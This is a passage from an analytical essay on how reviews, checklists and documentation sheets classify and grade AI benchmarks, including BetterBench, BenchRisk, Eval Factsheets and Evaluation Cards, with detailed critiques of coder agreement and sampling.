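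If it did happen, splitting the facet into two questions would probably help more than adding raters. One could cover what the makers say they want to measure, and the other what kind of score they report. The psychiatrists' boundaries factor could be split the same way, into whether a response says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. Raters A and C could then agree on both facts even if they disagreed about how good the response is.

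## Literature reviews in which researchers classify many benchmarks

The 36 instruments in Cohn and Hernández-Orallo's study are too few, and too deliberately varied, to show how common any kind of evaluation is. Literature reviews classify hundreds, but with that many, often only one person codes each paper. A large sample can also be as unrepresentative as a small one.

### How a review produces a count

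Reviewers usually search conference proceedings or databases for certain words and discard the papers that don't fit. They then write a codebook, which is a rubric for classifying the papers, apply it and count the results. Their choices at every step can change the counts.

Suppose researchers have published 1,000 evaluations, of which 950 are benchmarks and 50 are trials in which people work with an AI system. A search for the word "benchmark" might find 760 of the benchmarks (80%) but only 5 of the trials (10%). Trials would then make up 0.7% of the sample instead of 5%, however carefully the reviewers classified it.

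Coding errors matter most for rare categories. If *p* is the true share of papers in a category, *s* the proportion of those papers that coders recognise, and *f* the proportion of other papers that they put there by mistake, the review will report a share of

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If 5% of papers belong in a category, and a review correctly includes 90% of those but wrongly includes 10% of the rest, it will report a share of 14%, and about two thirds of the papers it puts in the category won't belong there. Random errors tend to make a rare kind of evaluation look more common than it is.

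A strict default score can make gaps in benchmark coverage look larger. For *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two coders scored 16 alignment benchmarks from 0 to 2 on eight dimensions. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 over all 128 scores but 0.577 on the dimension for how a model handles an unclear request. In doubtful cases, the coders gave a 0 unless the benchmark explicitly tested this. The paper calls the rule conservative, and it does avoid giving benchmarks undeserved credit, but it also favors the paper's main claim that tests are missing, because every doubtful case scored 0 adds to the apparent gap.

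Agreement also depends on what coders are asked to judge. For *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, a second reviewer assigned each paper to one of five broad topics without seeing the first reviewer's choices. They agreed on 226 papers (86%), with a kappa of 0.81. Agreement can be lower on questions that sound more factual. Coders for *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, identified the main model each paper tested. They agreed on 72% of 177 papers, with a kappa of 0.68, below the target of 0.80 that the researchers had set in advance.

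### Six paradigms of evaluation

Burden and colleagues wanted to cover the whole field, so they looked for papers that differed from one another. They chose mostly papers from the previous five years and added some older ones that researchers still use. They left out research on how AI systems work internally, purely theoretical papers, and studies of how people react to AI.

They annotated each paper on eleven dimensions, sometimes assigning several values on one dimension. Three dimensions concern goals: which property the evaluators examine (performance, fairness, safety, robustness and reliability, other behaviour, or cost), what kind of subject they test, and how they summarise the results. For a self-driving car, the summary might be its average performance over many journeys, its worst accident, a curve relating braking errors to rainfall, or a detailed description of a single failure.

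Five dimensions concern methods. One is task origin. The others are whether evaluators report scores directly or infer an underlying construct; whether the tasks are fixed, newly generated, adapted to earlier answers or chosen by a person during the test; what standard evaluators judge answers against; and whether the system selects an answer or produces one. The last three describe the evaluators' culture, meaning their discipline, their role (researcher, deployer or regulator) and whether they want to compare systems, understand them or obtain assurance about them.

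Burden and colleagues used these annotations and their own knowledge of the field to identify six "paradigms", or styles of evaluation that combine certain goals, methods and assumptions.

| Paradigm | What evaluators typically do | Example | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems by their average performance on the same tasks | ImageNet | 72 | 57% |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | Checking whether a model that has learned "A is B" also knows that "B is A" | 18 | 14% |
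| Construct-oriented | Infer an underlying ability from the results | Estimating a model's ability in school mathematics with methods from human testing | 15 | 12% |
| Safety evals | Search for dangerous or harmful behaviour | Red-teaming a language model | 13 | 10% |
| Formal testing and verification | Seek guarantees or limits on failure | Checking a self-driving system | 10 | 7.9% |
| Real-world impact | Measure what changes when people use a system | Studying how helpful people find a model for mathematics | 4 | 3.2% |

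The percentages work out to a total of 126 papers, but the counts add up to 132 because a few papers belong to more than one paradigm. One of these papers used language models to write a large set of questions about risky behaviour, so it counts as both a benchmark and a safety eval.

The boundaries between paradigms depend partly on why researchers built a test. A set of 500 puzzles belongs to benchmarking if its makers want to rank ten models, and to the exploratory paradigm if they want to find out whether models plan ahead. A reviewer could therefore reclassify a paper without disputing anything about the test. Only four papers are in the real-world paradigm, so moving four more into it would double its share.

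Burden and colleagues acknowledge that some values are hard to tell apart. A paper that reports accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard questions may be giving three averages or a rough account of how performance depends on difficulty. They say such ambiguities can lead raters to disagree about both dimensions and paradigms. They published their annotated list, but their paper gives no agreement statistic, so readers cannot tell how often raters disagreed.

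They also drew a map on which papers with similar annotations appear close together. They measured the difference between two papers by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of the papers' distinct values that both share. If two papers have six values each and share four, they have eight distinct values in total, so the distance is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. They then placed the papers in two dimensions with UMAP, a program designed to keep close neighbours together.

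Burden and colleagues found clusters that correspond to the paradigms. This suggests that certain goals and methods go together, but it does not independently confirm the six categories, because the same researchers used the same dimensions to describe the categories. An annotator who already regards a paper as a safety eval may be more inclined to record its motivation as "assurance". UMAP can also exaggerate the separation between groups, so empty space on a UMAP plot is poor evidence of a sharp boundary.

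These shares may not hold for the field as a whole. Burden and colleagues suspect that their sample contains too many benchmarks because of the recent focus on language models, while their search for unusual papers would have raised the share of rare paradigms. They still found only four real-world studies, which is some evidence that such studies were scarce in the literature they searched. But trials of AI assistants in hospitals or call centres may well appear in medical or economics journals instead.

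### Construct validity in 445 language-model benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined whether language model benchmarks measure what their makers say they measure. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for the three language processing conferences). Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to remove papers that did not introduce a benchmark, had a benchmark that needed audio or video, or were mainly about something else, which left 522. Human reviewers then kept 445.

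To check the automated step, the researchers classified 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. They judged nine relevant, and the model had kept eight of those. At that rate, the review missed about 55 relevant papers. But because this estimate is based on only nine papers, the model could have kept anywhere from about 52% to almost 100% of the relevant papers.

Twenty-nine specialists coded the papers using a codebook that covers the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure, the task, the scoring metric and the makers' claims. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the official one. After the main reviewer coded a paper, a second person fitted the reviewer's answers to a shorter list of options, and the main reviewer checked the result.

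According to the review, 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of most papers could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

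Some figures depend heavily on how one counts. Exact matching was at least part of the scoring in 81% of benchmarks but the only method in 41%. The figure for convenience sampling, which means using whatever test items are easy to get, is unclear. Bean and colleagues say in their results that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and "another 27.0%" used it partly, which adds up to 39.3%, but in their recommendations they give the total as 27.0%.

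### How far Bean and colleagues' reviewers agreed

Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Agreement averaged 68% over 30 questions. Bean and colleagues corrected this figure for chance with the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa but assumes that chance agreement is 1/*k* for a question with *k* options. The average kappa was 0.524, which they describe as moderate and as supporting the coding's overall reliability.

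The average combines very different questions. The table gives the number of papers on which both reviewers chose the same answer, calculated from the published percentages. The total is 41 because five of the 46 papers did not pass both reviewers' inclusion check.

| Question | Result in the full review | Same answer | Brennan–Prediger kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the task plausibly measure the phenomenon? | not given as a headline figure | 39 of 41 | 0.93 |
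| Do the authors compare models with people? | 32% yes | 33 of 41 | 0.61 |
| Do the authors address validity? | 53% gave evidence | 22 of 41 | 0.31 |
| Is the definition contested? | 48% of definitions | 20 of 41 | 0.32 |
| How close is the task to real use? | under 10% complete real-world tasks | 13 of 41 | 0.15 |
| Is the phenomenon defined? | 78% yes | 22 of 41 | 0.07 |

The answers on definitions are especially unreliable. Two reviewers gave 82 answers about the 41 papers and disagreed on 19 papers. Each disagreement includes one "no". If 78% of the answers were "yes", as in the full review, only about 18 were "no", so hardly any papers can have received a "no" from both reviewers. The sample may have contained a higher share of "no" answers than the full review, but even then a list of the benchmarks without definitions would depend heavily on who had read which paper.

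The finding about real-world tasks is more reliable than its kappa suggests. Random classification errors would probably have inflated such a small share, so the true share may be even lower. This reasoning does not hold if the reviewers shared a strict idea of what counts as a real-world task, and the double coding would not reveal that.

The choice of coefficient also makes agreement look better on some questions. Bean and colleagues preferred the Brennan–Prediger kappa because Cohen's kappa can fall sharply when one answer is very common. But the Brennan–Prediger kappa rises with the number of options on the form, including options nobody uses. The published value of 0.32 for contested definitions corresponds to four options, but the results list only three, which would give 0.23.

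Bean and colleagues also matched papers to reviewers by expertise. This probably helped reviewers understand the papers, but it makes comparisons between subjects harder to interpret. If alignment benchmarks appear to have more contested definitions than coding benchmarks, the reason may be that the alignment reviewers were stricter. The finding that 16% of papers used statistical methods has a different problem, because Bean and colleagues report reviewer agreement for 30 questions but not for that one.

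### Pass-or-fail scoring in 210 safety benchmarks

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues applied ideas from safety engineering to 210 benchmarks. They searched machine-learning, language and fairness conferences and a preprint library for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a safety-related word, such as "privacy", "bias" or "red teaming". They took a broad view of safety that includes unfairness and other social harms.

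| What Yu and colleagues counted | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only risks that are already known and understood | 170 | 81% |
| Uses pass-or-fail results as its main or only measure | 166 | 79% |
| Tests a single exchange with the model | 143 | 68% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

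They stopped when further papers no longer added new patterns, which qualitative researchers call saturation. They seemed to reach it after 160 benchmarks and coded another 50 to confirm it. This is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of benchmark exist, but it can easily miss rare ones. If the papers are in random order, a pattern that occurs in 1% of benchmarks has a 61% chance of not appearing in a set of 50 (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

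Saturation does not show that the percentages are right either. Yu and colleagues argue that the main patterns appeared consistently well before they stopped sampling, and so are unlikely to be peculiarities of the sample. But every batch came from the same search. If that search favoured simple question-and-answer tests, the percentages would have stabilised at figures that overstated how common such tests are.

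Two authors first coded ten benchmarks separately and discussed their differences. The team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second author checked each classification. This procedure catches careless errors, but a checker who can see the first answer may accept a debatable classification they would not have chosen themselves. The paper gives no kappa for this coding, though its checklist for benchmark makers includes reporting inter-rater reliability for human or automated judges. Yu and colleagues say readers should treat the exact counts as "indicative trends rather than precise measurements".

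The 79% figure for pass-or-fail scoring is probably one of the more reliable, because papers normally state how they calculate scores. But pass-or-fail scoring is not necessarily a fault, since the loss of information comes mainly from combining unlike failures in one percentage. If a chatbot fails 2 of 100 tests, the result is the same whether it was mildly rude twice or explained how to make a poison twice. A benchmark could keep its pass-or-fail marks and report them separately for minor and serious harms.

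These scores also don't account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of requests for sexual content and 85% of those for violent or extremist content. In a large collection of real conversations, about 5.9% of queries were for sexual content and 0.8% were for violent or extremist content. By this estimate, requests for sexual content that the model fails to refuse make up 1.15% of all queries, and those for violent or extremist content make up 0.12%, about a tenth as many, despite the similar refusal rates. The paper's main text swaps the two categories, but the appendix has them right. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the test questions.

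Results weighted by use reflect how many people use a model as well as how well it answers. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm to American teenagers from poor answers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, yet the estimated harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers put its platform's share of users at 59%, against 3% for Claude. A regulator may need the harm estimate, but it would mislead someone choosing between the two models.

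### Categories that are small by definition

The 81% figure for known risks comes from the Rumsfeld matrix, which sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. Yu and colleagues put 170 benchmarks under "known knowns", such as toxic language, and 33 under "known unknowns", which include searches for new ways to get around a model's safeguards. Only five dealt with "unknown knowns", which researchers understand but safety testers overlook, and two with "unknown unknowns", which nobody has foreseen.

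The last two numbers were almost certain to be small. Once many safety benchmarks test for a problem, safety testers no longer overlook it, so it is no longer an "unknown known". Nobody can write a test for a specific risk that they have not foreseen, and the two benchmarks that Yu and colleagues place in the final category instead use open-ended methods, such as letting many agents interact and watching what happens. It would be more informative to count the benchmarks that can reveal behaviour their designers did not specify, which a reader could judge from the test procedure.

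### Social risks, from Rauh and colleagues to later reviews

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim that safety evaluations neglect social risks. They collected more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. They searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and the documentation of major models, followed citations, and invited submissions through an online form. They counted red-teaming and studies of people using AI as evaluations, so they were more likely to find such work than if they had searched only for benchmarks.

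They found three gaps. Most evaluations examined only text; four examined audio output and none examined video. Few covered malicious use, threats to human autonomy, or social, economic and environmental harm. Most tested a model's output by itself, without studying the model's users or the effects on society.

Rauh and colleagues counted no video tests partly because of their rules for inclusion. They included only evaluations that someone had already applied to a generative AI system, and they mention in a footnote that tests for harmful video existed but did not meet this condition. Their count therefore shows only that researchers had not published results from using such tests on video generators.

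They also warn that a large number of evaluations does not mean good coverage. Representation and toxicity had the most evaluations, with 95, but 23% of those measured bias through associations between gender and occupation. This is partly because researchers reused existing tests. Winogender and Winobias were written to study how programs work out whom a pronoun refers to, but other researchers adopted them as general tests of bias, and the same narrow idea spread to image models. More versions of the same test raise the count but may add very little to what is known about bias involving religion, age or disability.

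In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 developer reports published at model release with 248 later sources, most of them by outside evaluators. They looked for seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

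Whether bias is a neglected subject therefore depends on whose reports one reads. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they cannot use benchmarks to find out what its developer paid data workers or how much electricity training used. The developer has to disclose that information. In interviews, developers told Reuel and colleagues that such disclosures had low priority unless they helped sell a product or satisfy a rule.

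The two reviews are only partly comparable. Reuel and colleagues considered only effects that can be assessed without knowing how a model will be used, and excluded effects on trust, inequality and employment. Rauh and colleagues found the least work in the area that includes these effects. By 2026, Li and colleagues found a different pattern in the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they classified, which covered a broad range of risks but used immature methods. These benchmarks only test agents, so the finding does not show that anyone had filled the earlier gaps in evaluating social risks.

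### Gaps that recur and gaps that depend on the sample

The rules of each review decided in advance what it could hardly find.

| Review | Sample | Largely or wholly outside the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rauh and colleagues | More than 200 safety evaluations, 2018–2023 | Tests not yet applied to generative AI; publications not in English |
| Burden and colleagues | 126 papers chosen for variety | Interpretability; studies of how people react to AI |
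| Bean and colleagues | 445 language-model benchmarks from six conferences | Audio and video; benchmarks from companies and specialist journals |
| Yu and colleagues | 210 safety benchmarks | Evaluations without "benchmark" in the title or abstract |
| Reuel and colleagues | 186 release reports and 248 later sources | Effects on people and society; dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons |

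In nearly all of these reviews, researchers found few tests that involve people or real use. Rauh and colleagues found few studies of human interaction, Burden and colleagues found four papers on real-world impact, and 68% of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed consist of single exchanges. Barres and colleagues, who had a language model classify 522 benchmarks, found that the benchmarks almost never involve working with colleagues. These findings measure different things, since a long conversation can be artificial and a real task can need only one answer. Still, it would be surprising if researchers who searched in such different ways had all missed a large body of work.

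A second recurring finding is that most tests stay the same from one system to the next. Fixed tasks were typical of the benchmarking papers in Burden and colleagues' sample and account for 89% of Yu and colleagues' benchmarks. Tests that adapt or generate new items were also rare among the 36 instruments. This finding is more trustworthy than one about definitions or realism because raters can usually tell from the documentation whether a test is fixed. The finding that few benchmarks give more weight to worse failures is less well established, though Li and colleagues also remark on it.

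Two reviews use different standards to assess how benchmarks treat statistical uncertainty. Yu and colleagues report that 94% of benchmarks acknowledge it, counting even a sentence warning that results may vary. Bean and colleagues report that 16% of papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Both figures could be true of the same set of papers, but only the second concerns whether readers can tell a real difference from noise.

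Other gaps are specific to the sample a review used. Bean and colleagues excluded audio and video, so their review can't confirm or refute the modality gap that Rauh and colleagues found. Formal verification makes up 7.9% of the papers Burden and colleagues reviewed, but a search of software-engineering or control-theory journals would probably give a higher figure. The 57% share for benchmarking can't be compared with the reviews by Bean and colleagues or Yu and colleagues, because they collected only benchmarks.

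All these reviews count publications or reports rather than how often people run a test. A benchmark that every major developer uses adds as much to the total as one that nobody has used since its publication. Companies also run tests they never publish. A kind of evaluation can therefore be rare in the literature but routine in practice, or the reverse.

### When a rare category is not a neglected need

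Some evaluations are rare because a few are enough. Ten laboratories might need different tests for ten programming languages, but they could all use the same method to measure electricity consumption. A health ministry might also learn more from one large trial of an AI system in hospitals than from fifty sets of medical examination questions. Counting one paper for the trial and fifty for the examinations doesn't show which kind the ministry needs more of.

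Other kinds of evaluation are rare because nobody knows how to do them. Formal verification requires a detailed understanding of how a system works, which Burden and colleagues note is lacking for many of the most advanced systems. Funding more verification papers would not necessarily produce a proof that a chatbot will never reveal private data, because research into how the chatbot works might have to come first. Real-world trials are difficult for more practical reasons. They need participants and ethical safeguards, and the model may be out of date before the results appear.

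A reviewer who wants to show that a gap matters has to name a decision that existing evaluations cannot support, as Rauh and colleagues do for artificial speech. Speech-recognition systems are known to work less well for some dialects, and speech generators could easily have the same fault, since their training recordings probably favour some voices over others. At the end of 2023 the researchers found no tool for checking this in generative systems, so a developer who wanted to know whether a voice assistant spoke some dialects badly would have had to devise a test.

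## Quality checklists and documentation sheets

Literature reviews describe large collections of tests, but someone choosing a benchmark needs to know how it was built and whether its results are trustworthy. Researchers have designed two kinds of tools for this. Checklists let outsiders score a benchmark against a list of good practices. Documentation sheets are unscored and consist of standard questions about how the evaluation works, ideally answered by the benchmark's maker.

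### Describing an instrument and grading it

A benchmark's grade depends on what the grader wants from it, as with the preferred values in the 2022 facets. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) gives a benchmark credit for making its test data accessible, while the BenchRisk checklist in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) gives credit for withholding the data from model developers. Two raters could therefore agree on all the facts about a benchmark and still give it opposite marks.

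Both marks are defensible, because a researcher who wants to reproduce a result needs the questions, while a company choosing a chatbot would worry that developers had trained their models on them. A reader who doesn't share the graders' purpose therefore has little reason to accept their mark.

### BetterBench

Reuel and colleagues surveyed the literature and interviewed more than twenty policymakers, developers, researchers and users of AI models. From this they derived 46 criteria, grouped by stages in a benchmark's life. The design criteria cover whether the makers define what they are testing, involve subject experts and report human performance. The implementation criteria include working code and a script that reproduces the published results. The documentation criteria include the licence and known limitations, and the maintenance criteria include a contact person.

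The authors kept only criteria that benchmark makers control and that interviewees also agreed on. They left out features that outsiders can't easily check or whose value depends on context, such as how easily a developer could raise a score without improving the ability being tested. This probably makes scoring more consistent, but it excludes some of the questions that matter most to users.

A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 for not addressing it. Reviewers average the points within each stage and skip criteria that don't apply. Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 or more reasonably good. They report the design average separately and combine the other stages into a "usability" score.

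Three authors first scored the same benchmark and clarified the instructions where they had read them differently. At least two authors then independently reviewed each of 24 benchmarks and agreed on a final score. They could call in a third reviewer but never needed to. The reviewers could therefore resolve their disagreements, but the final scores do not show how many there were.

The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and only 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their results. For fourteen, the makers had neither tested the same model several times nor reported statistical uncertainty. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had the lowest overall score, at 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, got 11.0. Developers had reported results on both without mentioning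 the difference in quality. These scores are from 2024 and may be out of date, since a benchmark's makers can add a missing script or contact address at any time.

### How equal weights can reward the weaker benchmark

Every criterion has the same weight, so adding comments to the code can raise the overall average as much as defining what the benchmark measures. If all 46 criteria apply, either can raise it by 15/46, or about 0.33 points.

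Suppose two research groups each make a benchmark for the bank's chatbot, and a reviewer scores them on ten of the criteria. Four concern validity: defining the concept, explaining how the task reflects it, involving experts, and explaining how to interpret the score. The other six are practical: a licence, a quick-start guide, code comments, a list of required software, a contact person, and a feedback channel.

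| | Points on each validity criterion | Points on each practical criterion | Mean with equal weights | Mean with validity counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark A** | 5 | 15 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| **Benchmark B** | 15 | 5 | 9.0 | 10.7 |

With equal weights, A passes the threshold of 10 and B fails. If the validity criteria count double, the result reverses. B's makers could probably fix its faults in a few days, but A's makers might have to write new questions.

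Separate design and usability scores make such a trade-off easier to see, but the figures for MMLU and GPQA are single averages. Within the design score, stating what random guessing would achieve also counts as much as defining the concept. Design and usability scores had a correlation of 0.69 across the 24 benchmarks, so extreme cases like A may be uncommon. But the same reviewers scored both, and a good impression of one may have influenced the other.

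Different weights would not solve the whole problem, because Reuel and colleagues did not assess construct validity, which they thought would require experts in each subject. Benchmark makers can get full marks for clearly explaining how their task reflects the concept, even if the explanation is unconvincing. Reuel and colleagues also acknowledge that makers could concentrate on the easy criteria, but reply that the result would still be better than a benchmark that met none. That is true, but it doesn't help someone choosing between two benchmarks.

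### BenchRisk

McGregor and colleagues treated benchmark quality as a risk management problem. They asked how a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and what its makers could do to prevent that. They worked through 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can fail, along with 196 mitigations that make a failure less likely or less serious.

Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, set by expert judgement, and a likelihood that starts at 1. Risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for reducing it. For example, developers may be able to run a test as often as they like and tune their models to it. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8, so the initial risk is 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and earns 0.56 points. A second measure that halved the remaining likelihood would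 add only 0.12 points.

McGregor and colleagues add up a benchmark's points in each of five dimensions and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100. Longevity is how well a benchmark stays useful over time, and correctness is freedom from bias in the results. Comprehensiveness is how well the benchmark covers its stated subject, consistency is freedom from random variation, and intelligibility is how well users can understand the results. The table shows five of the 26 benchmarks, including AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and WinoGrande, which tests common-sense reasoning.

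| | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 | 51 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 | 4 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 | 11 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 | 11 |

Reporting a benchmark's lowest dimension score as well as its mean helps keep high scores on some dimensions from hiding low scores on others. WinoGrande has the third-highest mean of the 26 benchmarks but ties for eighteenth when they are ranked by their lowest score. Its longevity score is poor because its makers published the data, as academic researchers normally do.

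BenchRisk's scores are less precise than they look. The starting likelihood of 1 is a worst-case assumption, and the severities and reductions are opinions. The scores also depend on which failures the authors thought to list. They began with two MLCommons benchmarks and acknowledge that this may favour the benchmarks they examined early. BenchRisk authors had also helped to make three of the 26 benchmarks, including AILuminate, which scored highest. The earlier MLCommons benchmark, another of the three, scored only 41, so having an author on both teams did not guarantee a high score. BenchRisk also rewards benchmarks that are designed for business decisions and kept largely private, as AILuminate is.

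To test agreement, five of the authors separately scored BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. They agreed unanimously on 117 of the 196 mitigations, one rater dissented on 33, and they split three to two on 46. Pairs of raters agreed about 79% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, which is below the minimum Krippendorff recommends even for tentative conclusions, even though the raters had helped create the scheme. McGregor and colleagues found that most disagreements came from mistakes or subjective judgements. For the published scores, a second reviewer discussed each rating with the first, which should have caught some mistakes.

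### Do the two checklists agree?

McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between their BenchRisk scores and those from BetterBench. For instance, GPQA's overall BetterBench score is twice MMLU's, but their mean BenchRisk scores are 43 and 40. This is partly because the two checklists reward opposite practices on public data.

This is weaker evidence that the scores are unrelated than it may seem, because the two samples share only about fourteen benchmarks. With so few, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

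It would be more useful to know whether either score predicts how well a benchmark serves its users. McGregor and colleagues tested whether benchmarks with high longevity scores stayed difficult for longer. Only seven benchmarks had the necessary data, and one of them, the private version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, had a high longevity score. Models improved more slowly on it, but the researchers say the sample is far too small to draw a conclusion.

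### Eval Factsheets

Researchers at Meta wanted a standard description that would work for any evaluation, from image recognition to conversation. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, organise a questionnaire of 27 questions, some of them optional, under five dimensions:

- **Context:** who made the evaluation, when, and for what purpose, such as research or choosing between models.
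- **Scope:** which abilities and properties it measures, and whether the model receives and produces text, images or something else.
- **Structure:** where the questions and reference answers came from, how many there are, and whether they change.
- **Method:** who or what judges the answers, by what procedure, and how much access to the model the evaluator needs.
- **Alignment:** what evidence there is that the results are reliable, valid and robust. The word has nothing to do here with the values of an AI system.

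A shortened sheet for Humanity's Last Exam might look like this.

| Dimension | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI; January 2025; research |
| Scope | Expert-level academic knowledge and reasoning; text and some images in, text out |
| Structure | New questions and answers by specialists; 2,500 public questions (medium size); static |
| Method | A language model compares answers with the official ones; needs only the model's outputs; private test set held back |
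| Alignment | Specialists wrote the questions; the public ones may enter training data; the selection depended on which models failed in 2024 |

This is easier to fill in than the eighteen facets because many answers are plain facts. A rater doesn't have to decide whether the exam is "realistic" or a "toy", and readers can judge that from the facts, but free-text answers are harder to count and compare.

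A complete sheet can still contain very little evidence of validity. The last row is the weakest. Specialists wrote the questions, which is a reason to expect them to be good but doesn't establish that a higher score means greater expertise.

Bordes and colleagues call the five dimensions independent, but some topics belong in several places. Training exposure, for example, is listed as a property an evaluation can measure, as a drawback of using existing datasets, and as a known limitation, so two people could record the same problem in different sections.

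The questionnaire was tested on three well-known evaluations, and even these completed examples contain doubtful entries. One lists ImageNet as "large" with 14 million images, although the questionnaire's own definitions would make it "very large". Another describes MT-Bench, a test of conversation, as dynamic and continuously updated, but gives its size as 80 questions and warns that models may memorise them. This error probably comes from confusing MT-Bench with Chatbot Arena, a related evaluation that does collect new conversations. It would mislead someone looking for tests that resist memorisation.

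### A framework meant to avoid another taxonomy

Readers have to learn each new scheme's categories and translate them into those of earlier schemes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, tried to avoid this by organising terms that evaluators already use, "without imposing new taxonomies or rigid formats".

Carro and colleagues' framework has seven elements: the target of the evaluation, the task, the system under test, the inputs, the method for judging outputs, the measurement, and the analysis of results. Most have sub-elements. For the system under test, for instance, an evaluator records its identity, such as its name and version, and its operating conditions, such as the tools it may use and its computing budget. The framework has no prescribed order of steps, and an evaluation need not include every element.

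Their approach works well for comparing evaluations in words, and policymakers can use it without learning codes. They demonstrated it on three papers. But it doesn't specify a closed list of values for each element, so two readers could describe the same test in ways that no program could match. Someone would have to write a rubric before counting how many evaluations have a certain feature.

A framework also cannot rely entirely on existing terms when researchers use the same word differently. Carro and colleagues note that researchers often call both the person who labels test data and the person who judges a model's answers an "annotator". They reserve "annotator" for the first and call the second an "evaluator". The distinction is helpful, but it is a new rule about terminology. They have reduced the number of new categories, but they still had to make choices about them.

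### Evaluation Cards

By 2026, researchers had proposed so many documentation formats that combining them required a separate project. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a website they built to combine information about benchmarks, models and individual test results. To make it reflect existing recommendations, they first reviewed the literature, selecting 52 of 748 candidate sources and extracting 730 recommendations about evaluation.

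Two reviewers independently classified each recommendation. Cohen's kappa was 0.895 for general class (such as evaluation or audit), 0.870 for type (such as a challenge or a requirement) and 0.865 for theme. On questions that allowed several answers, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.916 and 0.964. These are among the highest figures for any classification discussed so far, but the reviewers were classifying short extracts that contained the relevant words. The calculations also left out recommendations that either reviewer had not classified, about 5% of them for theme.

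The team used a different method to assign the site's 635 benchmarks to one or more of 18 categories, so the agreement figures do not apply to them. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 made the first assignments from the benchmarks' names alone. It put JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge other models' answers, under law, and a pathology test called PathMCQA under common-sense reasoning. People then inspected the results, changed 17 of the 635 (2.7%), and left four ambiguous cases unchanged.

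That low rate of correction doesn't show that 97% of the assignments were right, since the reviewers could see the model's answers. Reuel and colleagues call the categories a first pass and use them mainly for filtering. They also misstate the size of their sample as 635. They combined 518 and 37 benchmarks to get 555 and then merged fifteen pairs of duplicates, which should leave 540.

The site shows whether a result includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how much of the benchmark's documentation is available, who reported the result, and whether other reports differ by more than 5% of the scale. It doesn't grade evaluations. Completeness is the average over 28 fields, where an empty field counts as 0, a full one as 1, and a partly filled one as a fraction.

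Reuel and colleagues found a median completeness of 10.7%, or three of 28 fields, and conclude that documentation is thin. But the figure is heavily affected by how they collected the data. Most fields come from cards that a program generates from papers and websites, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among benchmarks with results for GPT-5, completeness was 93% for those with a card and 11% for the others. The median therefore depends more on how many benchmarks the program had processed than on how well their makers had documented them, and a benchmark with an excellent paper but no card would look almost undocumented.

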